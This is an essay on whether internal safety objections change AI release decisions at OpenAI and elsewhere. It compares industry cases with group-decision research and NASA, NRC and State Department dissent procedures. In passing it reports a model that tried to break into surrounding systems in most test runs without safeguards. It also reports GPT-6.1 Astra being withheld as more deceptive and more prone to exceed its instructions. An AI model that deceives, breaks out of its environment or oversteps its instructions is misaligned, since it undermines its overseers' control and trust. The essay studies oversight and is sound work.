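The error rate of OpenAI's age check also supported the objectors. Engadget reports that the check at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, a kind of failure the advisers had predicted. At that rate, roughly one in eight minors who tried to use a feature meant only for adults would have gained access.

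OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. When trained on sexual material, the model also produced scenes of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual conversations before deciding on the product.

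The advisers got the result they wanted about two months after their warning, but it isn't clear how much they contributed to it. They may have given investors the argument about reputation, or the investors may have thought of it themselves. The same eight experts with the same evidence might have had less success if the product had been expected to earn billions.

### Releases and training that OpenAI held back

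Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

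This is the strongest public evidence that a safety body at an AI company has changed release decisions, because Kolter testified under oath that the committee itself had caused delays. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models it delayed, for how long and what it changed in the meantime. A two-day delay to finish a report would matter much less than a month spent rebuilding a filter. It is also unclear whether objections from staff led to any of the delays.

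The data requests may be the more useful lesson, because a committee can ask for data without having to show that the model is dangerous. The company has to produce the answer, and the release waits until it does. At Thiokol, the engineers had to find the missing evidence themselves, at night, while the shuttle launch stayed on schedule. A reviewer who isn't sure enough to refuse sign-off can still ask a precise question, and may find this much easier than telling an executive no.

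The committee can ask good questions only if it knows enough about what happens inside the company. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are part-time and found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that gives the committee a right of approval over safety matters, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need its consent.

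The origins of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are harder to trace. The first, which the company disclosed on August 18, was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, but didn't name any person or committee that had asked for the pause.

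The evidence about Astra led to a decision unusually fast. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the past few days, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This is how the burden of proof should work for a severe risk. Nobody had to prove that Astra was dangerous, because OpenAI's framework required it to stop further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards.

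However, it is unclear how much this rule contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Yet in September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and most companies would have paused something after that, whatever their framework required.

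The rule was also incomplete when OpenAI needed it. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. It therefore had to work out the safeguards while the release was pending. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and four days later declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

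OpenAI had some good evidence for this. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But a company can more easily persuade itself that a result is good enough if it hasn't stated its standard in advance.

The September pause, by contrast, began with an alert from an automated monitor, not with an objection from staff.

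OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month looks most like a reviewer's refusal. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

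OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it withheld the model. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the launch was due in October and that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. It isn't clear whether Jain, the testers or someone else first proposed withholding the model, or whether anybody argued for releasing it.

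Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. All the signatures in these cases came from people the company had chosen or from a committee of its board. An outside signer with no stake in the launch would be harder to pressure, although, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed, outsiders also depend on what the company lets them see.

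### Splitting up the Preparedness team

Shortly before these decisions, OpenAI reorganized the staff who assess severe risks. At the end of July 2026, it divided the Preparedness team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, moved to work on the risks of AI that improves itself.

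OpenAI denies disbanding the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. It told The Next Web that the research leaders for each kind of risk all report to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

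This argument has some merit. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, as The Next Web acknowledges, and an assessor who works beside the engineers will probably hear about a faulty test sooner. But that assessor may also find it harder to block a launch by colleagues they see every day. Someone also has to notice when two moderate risks add up to a severe one, such as when a model is fairly good at hacking and tends to ignore its instructions. A single central team could do this as part of its ordinary work.

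The assessors' independence depends heavily on who decides their pay and promotion. If Jain does, they have some protection from a product manager with a launch date. The drawback is that much now depends on one person, since a specialist who disagrees with Jain may have no other senior safety leader to turn to. OpenAI slowed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 within about two months of the change, so the new arrangement can produce a refusal. But OpenAI was then under more scrutiny than at almost any time in its history, so those two months are a poor guide to how the arrangement would work in a calmer year.

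### Why some objections held

| Case | What the objectors had | Could they block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Incomplete data and engineering judgment | Yes, until their managers reversed them | NASA launched |
| Bing test in India | Nothing, as they hadn't seen it | Only on paper | Microsoft ran the test |
| Bard | A written risk evaluation | No | Google launched it as an experiment |
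| GPT-4o update | A feeling that something was off | No | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it |
| Adult mode | Expert warnings and an error rate | No | OpenAI continued, then shelved it after investors objected |
| SSC's two formal requests | Not public | Yes | OpenAI delayed the models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor scores on alignment tests | Not public | OpenAI withheld the model |

Good evidence wasn't enough for Bard's reviewers, who lost even though they could point to particular answers that might have killed someone. The SSC's objectors had the formal power to stop the release and belonged to a body that management couldn't easily overrule. Thiokol's engineers had neither protection once their managers went into a private meeting.

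Test results seem to matter most when a company has decided beforehand how it will act on them. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression to set against several favorable numbers. With Astra, OpenAI applied a rule to the test results that it had published more than a year earlier. An employee who helps write such a rule is in effect objecting before anyone knows which launch it will delay, and probably meets much less resistance than a colleague who objects in launch week.

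The commercial pressure to release also differed. Google was chasing a rival when it launched Bard, whereas adult mode promised little profit and OpenAI had just released other models when it withheld GPT-6.1. The last two cases do not prove that safety reviewers can now stop any release. A better test would be a refusal that makes a company lose its lead over a competitor.

These cases can't show how often refusals succeed, because the public learned about most of the failures from journalists and former insiders, and about most of the successes from OpenAI or the chair of its own committee. They also don't show whether an anonymous refusal would work, because the people who could sign or refuse were known to their superiors.

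The GPT-4o case suggests a low-cost rule that would let any lead tester hold a launch for three working days by describing what they saw, without having to prove that it was dangerous. The launch team would have to investigate during that time, and the tester would then sign, refuse with reasons, or ask for one specific further test. If a faulty launch costs 50 times as much as a week's delay, the hold is worthwhile whenever it has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of catching the fault. Most hunches from an experienced tester should exceed that threshold.

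## Debating the release openly under real names

In an open debate, staff can question, correct and add to an objection before anyone decides. A tester who holds a launch for three days on a hunch still has to find out whether the hunch is right, and a colleague may know the fact that would settle it. A survey or reporting line mostly passes on an objection as its author first wrote it.

Suppose a cyber tester knows that a model can write a working attack on factory software, but only if it can read the software's source code. A product manager knows that the launch version will let users upload whole folders of code. A safeguards engineer knows that the filter for dangerous requests reads the user's message but skips attached files. None of these facts seems alarming alone, and in a survey each person might write a mild comment or nothing. Together they mean that an attacker can upload the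 code and get a working attack, but nobody will notice this until someone has heard all three.

### Why groups miss what their members know

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Each member of a group holds facts that the others lack, and the group must pool these facts to see which choice is best. Garold Stasser and William Titus devised the standard experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose one of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four good and four bad. When every member read all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose A.

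In other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and everyone got a different two. For A's rivals, members read all the good points but only some of the bad ones, so that at least one rival looked better than A. Together, the four members had every fact and could have worked out that A was best, but only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, combined 65 of these studies, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone already knew than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts. Groups did better when they brought up more of the unshared facts. Meeting in person or by computer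 made no difference, so a company with remote staff doesn't need to bring its testers together in one place.

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, traced groups' failure to use what individual members know to three habits. People start negotiating over which option should win before they have exchanged what they know. They mention facts that everyone has or that support their own preference, and they trust a fact more if someone else can confirm it. These habits make it harder for a lone tester to get an unusual result taken seriously. Debate is therefore most useful when people know different things. If five reviewers have read only the same report, a vote would probably work about as well.

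Disagreement helps groups use information that is divided among their members. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed found the right one significantly more often, even when nobody had preferred that candidate at the start, and they did best when one member had. The groups that disagreed also discussed the candidates more, and less one-sidedly.

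This is the best experimental argument for open dissent, because it implies that an objector can be wrong about the release and still improve the decision. A tester who wants a delay because of the biology results may be mistaken, but debating it may bring out something important about the filters. The benefit isn't guaranteed, since Stasser and Titus saw none in groups split between the two weaker candidates.

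Real names also help bring out facts that only one member of a group knows. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum, groups mentioned more of these facts when the researchers announced which member knew most about each subject. If a panel knows that a speaker ran the cyber trials, it has a reason to consider a fact that only the speaker can confirm.

The people in these experiments failed to pool what they knew, even though they had no careers at stake and no reason to hide anything. A release panel that includes a frightened tester and an impatient vice president will probably do worse.

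### Psychological safety

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, who studies leadership at Harvard Business School, compared drug errors across hospital teams. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but they reported more. Her explanation was that members of those teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes.

For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, admit errors and seek criticism, and their teams performed better.

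The study shows a correlation, and a team may also feel safe because it is doing well. More importantly for a release, psychological safety is a property of a team, but a launch meeting includes people from several teams and an executive who belongs to none of them. A tester who is frank with close colleagues may still stay silent in that meeting.

Psychological safety also affects only whether people speak. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring felt safe enough to write, but the tests continued. Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey wrote in 2025 that managers often confuse psychological safety with being nice, getting your way and job security. An AI company that promises its staff a safe environment should say which of these it is offering, and particularly whether it is offering job security.

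### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Several thrusters failed as it approached. NASA had to choose between bringing the two home in Starliner and making them wait months for a SpaceX capsule. Boeing thought its tests and models showed Starliner was safe. NASA's engineers weren't convinced that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down.

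People did object. One person involved later told NASA's investigators that it was "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Others described yelling in meetings, colleagues who muted their microphones and berated the safety engineers, and managers who ignored dissenting views. One official says in The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space* that the teams had no clear way to resolve conflicts and that this damaged many relationships. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator when the report came out, also blamed "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, Michigan Public (2026) reports.

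The cautious side won when NASA decided in August 2024 to return Starliner empty. The astronauts came home with SpaceX the following March. But it is hard to tell how much the dissent contributed. NASA attributes the decision to its review of flight data and ground tests of the thrusters. Bill Nelson, the administrator at the time, also cited the loss of two space shuttles, where worried engineers had not been heard. And NASA had another way to bring the crew home, which made it much easier to say no to Boeing. It is plausible that the objectors stopped NASA from accepting Boeing's models too early, but some of the people interviewed evidently felt ignored even though NASA chose the cautious option.

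The empty capsule had another propulsion failure on its way down, which NASASpaceflight (2026) regards as proof that NASA was right. The failure somewhat supports the engineers' doubts, but the capsule landed successfully, so a crew would probably have survived. The better argument for NASA's decision is that nobody in August could say how large the risk was.

An AI company usually has a fallback like the SpaceX capsule, because its customers can keep using the previous model while it investigates an objection. It should therefore be able to have the same argument with much less yelling. The yelling may do harm later, if an engineer whom colleagues berated over one capsule has doubts about the next and keeps quiet.

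### How open the AI companies are

Former OpenAI employees have described a company where people argue freely. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that ideas came from the bottom up and that nearly everything happened on Slack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult outside experts. OpenAI had just fired all three, so they had little reason to flatter it, though they had reason to contrast its past with its present.

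Employees can be free to disagree with their company without changing what it does. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 after "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024).

Public descriptions of debate inside Anthropic come largely from its leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he speaks to the whole company every two weeks about what is going on and takes questions. That month, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public letter that described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). These accounts can both be true, but neither describes employees arguing against a particular launch, which would be more informative than a general description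 of the culture.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later, the three published the letter quoted above, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and another advisory council.

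Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared and had kept his managers informed. He was told that he talked too much to outside safety groups.

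Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She also said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI rejects their account and told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. These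 included keeping outside evaluators inside the company and telling staff clearly how they may work with them.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't said what the three did. It may have good reasons not to, such as their privacy or a possible lawsuit. Both sides may also be partly right, since someone can break a rule about information while sincerely trying to do their job, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. None of the three has said that OpenAI fired them for opposing a release.

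The effect on other employees is the same whether or not the dismissals were justified. A tester who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same, so the safest response is to say less. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a dismissal that lowered a witness's chance of speaking up from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut a named warning's chance of success from 0.18 to 0.06.

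OpenAI could reduce this harm without publishing anyone's file. It could give dismissed employees its reasons in writing, and the SSC could ask an outside lawyer to check whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs, then publish the answer. If OpenAI is telling the truth, this review would help it more than another statement would.

### Resignations

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes into each launch without enough time for caution, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived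 by trial and error". He argued that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI systems act on their own. Robinson wants AI labs to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes, and he doesn't think new rules alone will achieve this.

If Robinson is right, a company could adopt every mechanism for dissent and still have no time to listen. His view deserves weight because he has seen more launches from the inside than almost anyone else who has spoken publicly. The comparison with nuclear power has limits, though, because a nuclear plant runs one well-understood design for decades, while an AI lab may replace its main product within weeks. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and it had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can easily check the complaint about pace by counting the working days between the final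 test report and each launch to see whether the number is shrinking.

Other employees have resigned over decisions that weren't about releasing a model. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, left in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. NPR (2026) reported that she objected to the process more than to any executive, and said that surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

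A public resignation attracts attention, but it usually comes after the decision and removes the objector from the next debate. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If leaving is easy, the people who care most may leave first, and those who stay complain less effectively. But a believable threat to leave can make managers listen. AI researchers can find new jobs easily, so both effects are probably strong. The threat works only if managers hear the objection before the employee leaves.

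### Safety in numbers

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day. The site later showed 1,171, and the programmer Simon Willison cites a count of 1,324.

According to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 of the first 1,134 signatories gave their names and 267, or 24 percent, signed anonymously. Anthropic had 533 signatories and OpenAI had 330. The site listed the employer beside each anonymous signature. If the organizers checked the anonymous signatories' identities, those signatures were confidential rather than strictly anonymous.

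The named signatories had unusually good protection. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the statement. A manager can hardly punish a researcher for signing a statement that the chief executive also signed. Two years earlier, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* had withheld their names.

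But that letter criticized its signatories' employers, while the 2026 statement asked for something the employers also wanted, so it is impossible to tell how much of the new openness came from the number of signatories and how much from their employers' agreement. The statement was also about government policy. It didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately, and it didn't oppose any model's release, so it is not dissent in the sense used here.

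A quarter of the signatories hid their names even though their bosses had signed. Some may have worried about publicity, future employers or their immigration status. A company won't remove those fears by making its managers more welcoming.

The protection also covers only the act of signing. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, both signed the statement. Two months later Wang had lost her job. OpenAI says the reasons had nothing to do with raising concerns.

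Staff who object to a particular release could protect themselves by objecting as a group. One way to do this is an information escrow, which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described in 2012. An outsider collects signed objections and passes them on only if enough people have signed, so nobody has to go first. If the threshold is five, a tester who is the only one to object loses nothing, because the objection isn't passed on. Small teams need a lower threshold, since the three people who ran the biology trials could never reach five. If too few people sign, the outsider should ask those who did whether they want their objections passed on anyway, because a lone objector may be the only person who has seen the fault.

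### Running the debate

A company should hold the debate after the main test results arrive and at least three working days before the decision, so that someone has time to check the points raised. Ten or twelve people are enough if they include whoever ran each important test. If twelve people each spend an hour writing and two hours talking, the debate takes 36 working hours, which is very little for a major launch.

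Everyone should write down their views before anyone senior speaks. Each note should separate what the writer saw from what the writer recommends, and the chair should circulate only the observations before the meeting. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, summarizes 2010 research by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, which found that people made worse decisions when they knew one another's preferences at the start. They also paid less attention to the facts that came afterward.

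The recommendations are still useful to the chair, who can see from them whether the panel needs another member who disagrees.

The meeting can begin with each person, starting with the most junior, sharing what nobody else in the room knows. In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, the less senior judges speak first in capital cases so that they don't just defer to their elders.

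The leader should speak last. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some team leaders to announce their own solution at the start and others to ask for everyone's views first. Teams with the second kind of leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. An executive who can't help showing a preference should skip the first hour of the debate and read the notes. John F. Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings during the Cuban missile crisis for a similar reason.

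The debate should end with a list of what the panel now knows and what it still disputes, not with a vote or a search for consensus, because people who expect to vote start bargaining. For each factual dispute, the chair names the test that would settle it, who will run it and the deadline. The teams working on Starliner needed a procedure like this. If no test can settle a dispute before the launch date, the executive should know, since that may be the best reason to move the date.

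The executive decides on a later day. A reviewer who defended the filters on Monday then has time to look at the logs and change their mind without doing so in front of everyone. A tester who stayed silent in the meeting also has one more chance to speak to the chair in private.

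## Recording a dissent and obliging someone to answer it

A debate can end with a clear list of disputed points and still change nothing, because the executive who later makes the decision doesn't have to respond to them. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring got a reply about the schedule. A duty to answer their objection would have required someone to address the monitoring.

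Under a duty to reply, the objector writes the objection down so that nobody can soften it on the way up. One named person has to answer it, because if it is addressed to "leadership", each leader can leave it to the others. The answer is due before the launch. If the objector finds it inadequate, they can take the objection to someone outside the chain of command that wants to ship. The objection and the answer go into the file on the decision, and somebody rereads the file months later to see who was right.

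Three US government agencies have run procedures like this for decades. Each leaves out at least one of these parts.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, created the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) program in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The program lets employees and contractors challenge a position the agency has already adopted. In 2006, the NRC added a non-concurrence process, which lets employees object to a document they are working on before anyone has signed it. A tester who objects to a model before its launch is in much the same position as those employees.

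The NRC's non-concurrence form has sections for the employee's objection, the immediate supervisor's opinion, and the agency's evaluation and final position. The form goes up the approval chain with the draft, so the person who signs the document sees the objection. Under the rules in force since November 2020, the manager who rules on the objection ranks above the person who will sign. Managers must not hold the objector accountable for any delay, and are to adjust the schedule where possible (NRC, 2020). AI companies should copy the rule about delays, since a tester who holds up a launch can expect to be blamed for it.

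A DPO is more like a small inquiry. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a comparison of federal dissent procedures for the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, describes the process. A panel of usually three people reviews the objection. Where possible, its members come from outside the chains of command involved, and one comes from a list the objector suggests. The panel first gets everyone to agree on a summary of the issues, then reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report. A senior manager makes and explains the decision, which the objector can appeal to the agency's top career official. According to NRC (2023), the manager must also set completion dates for any follow-up work and tell the objector if the work runs late.

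Everyone who handles a non-concurrence knows who filed it. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, the agency's own review of both processes, Harrison (2018) concluded that confidentiality wasn't practical for non-concurrences. A DPO can go through a surrogate, who carries questions and answers between the panel and the objector. The NRC calls this anonymous, but the surrogate knows the objector's name, so it is confidential as this report uses the term.

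NRC employees filed almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing professional opinions (DPOs) a year between 2010 and 2018. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004 and had decided 24 of them. These figures don't show how many objections led to changes, but some did. In 2019, an employee lost an objection to the handling of a new reactor fuel, but appealed and got the agency to clarify its policies. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that such results were "not uncommon".

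The DPO process is far too slow for a model release. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, though the target was 120. The goal is now 135 business days for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. That adds up to more than 42 weeks, and an AI company might release several models in that time.

Employees who use these processes often think it hurt them. In a 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, 75 percent reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63 percent exclusion from work and 25 percent missed promotions, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 percent felt that the agency had fully considered their views. The retaliation figures may come from as few as eight people, since they match six, five and two out of eight. No number out of eight gives 32 percent, so perhaps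 only a small part of the sample answered the retaliation questions.

The same caution applies to a more alarming result. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in 2016 every respondent who had filed a DPO described negative consequences, but it could confirm only that there was at least one such respondent. In a more useful survey of the whole agency, just 36 percent of employees thought that filing a DPO had no negative effect on a career, while 18 percent thought it did and 46 percent weren't sure. These are perceptions, and a bad review can have other causes, but believing that dissent hurts careers can be enough to keep employees quiet.

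Harrison's review collected more than 400 complaints and suggestions about the two processes. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the process worked, while the managers who ruled on them worried mostly about how much time it took. An AI company that judges its process by how quickly it closes objections would address the managers' main concern but not the objectors'.

### NASA after Columbia

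In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its way home. The investigating board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, and their funding doesn't depend on the projects they oversee. An engineer who disagrees with a project manager can therefore take the disagreement to someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule.

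NASA also created a formal dissent procedure. The two sides write a single document listing the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. A manager decides in writing. The objector can appeal repeatedly, up to the head of NASA, and at least two cases have gone that far. Both the opposing side and the managers know who the objector is.

The decision usually waits while the dispute continues. A manager can go ahead anyway, but must acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. This is a sensible compromise because a minor complaint can't stop a program, and an executive who overrides a serious one is on record as having done so. In urgent cases, the two sides can argue in person without writing the document.

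NASA's dissent procedure has no deadline. Nigel Packham, a flight safety manager at the agency, said that two cases he worked on took between four and seven months. NASA keeps no central record of dissents, so their number and outcomes are unknown. It does count reports to its separate anonymous safety line, though, and had received at least 808 by 2020. NASA forbids retaliation against dissenters, but Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found no specific penalties or means of enforcement in the policy.

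This procedure had existed for about 20 years when NASA and Boeing argued over Starliner, yet one official said the teams had no clear way to resolve conflicts. Perhaps people forgot about it during the argument. Only NASA employees can use it, so it may also have seemed a poor fit for a dispute with a contractor. AI companies could have the same problem with outside testers.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

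The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly because officials were leaking their disagreements to the press. A diplomat can send a message directly to the Policy Planning Staff in the secretary of state's office. The staff knows who sent it and generally replies within 60 days. There is no panel, and as of 2020 there was no right of appeal.

The department's rules require a reply, but the reply doesn't have to engage with the argument. Several former diplomats told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that replies may just restate the existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a 20-year veteran of the foreign service, used the channel to challenge the American embassy's political strategy in Iraq. He doesn't recall a formal reply. Long afterward, he heard informally that his memo had merit but "not enough to stop 'the train moving down the tracks.'"

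Dissent rarely seems to change policy. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public success stories at any of the six agencies they studied, though the State Department publishes so little about its dissent channel that outsiders could easily miss some. The department's diplomatic security bureau did use one officer's recommendations for vetting visa applicants when it met with White House staff. In 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the 51 diplomats who had signed a dissent on Syria, which was a better response than a form letter, though not a change of policy.

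Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, diplomats have used the channel only five to ten times a year. Some have faced retaliation for using it. In 1978, an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia who had sent several dissents. The ambassador kept the job for three more years. In the 1990s, the department's inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had punished two subordinates over a dissent. She received a reprimand but kept her post. The inspector general did not substantiate two complaints from 2014 and 2015.

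| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC DPO | NASA | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the objector's name | Everyone who handles the draft | The panel and the deciding manager, unless a surrogate files it | The opposing side and the managers | The Policy Planning Staff |
| Time allowed for an answer | No firm deadline | Goal of 135 business days | No firm deadline | Generally 60 days |
| Appeal | Only if the agency rejects the form as ineligible | Yes, for employees | Yes, up to the head of NASA | No |
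| Use per year | Almost 15 | A little over three | Not known | Five to ten |
| Reported retaliation | Most of a small group reported worse reviews | Every respondent in 2016 reported harm | No figures | At least two confirmed cases |

The NRC's non-concurrence process is the best template for release decisions because it takes place before the decision and puts the objection in front of the person who signs. Adding a joint statement of facts like NASA's would improve it.

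These procedures may be dangerous to a career partly because they are rarely used. A former diplomat called the Dissent Channel a "nuclear option", and an NRC director complained in 2017 of hearing senior executives say that "DPO's are nuclear bombs". When only three people a year file a form, colleagues are likely to remember their names. An AI company can avoid this by asking every tester and reviewer to fill in the same form before every launch, so that anyone who disagrees is answering a routine question, even if most people write only that they have no objection.

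### Where Anthropic sends internal feedback

Anthropic's rules cover part of this by sending staff comments on a draft Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve it, and to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward. The directors therefore receive the comments even if the chief executive rejects them, and should not be left uninformed as NASA's top officials were before the Challenger launch.

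But nobody has to answer the feedback. Anthropic says only that it "may also use this feedback to improve or refine the report". It sets no deadline for a response and doesn't specify whether the comments carry names, or whether the directors see them in full or in summary. An employee who finds a serious gap in the risk analysis therefore has less right to a response than one who reports a breach of the policy, because Anthropic must investigate reported breaches.

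Anthropic already has a limited form of later review. When it deploys certain powerful models internally between Risk Reports, it must discuss in the next report how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has since learned. It could easily extend this requirement to public launches and list each objection that was still open at launch. An outside firm also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That firm could confirm that staff comments reached the board, but it isn't asked to judge whether anyone took them seriously.

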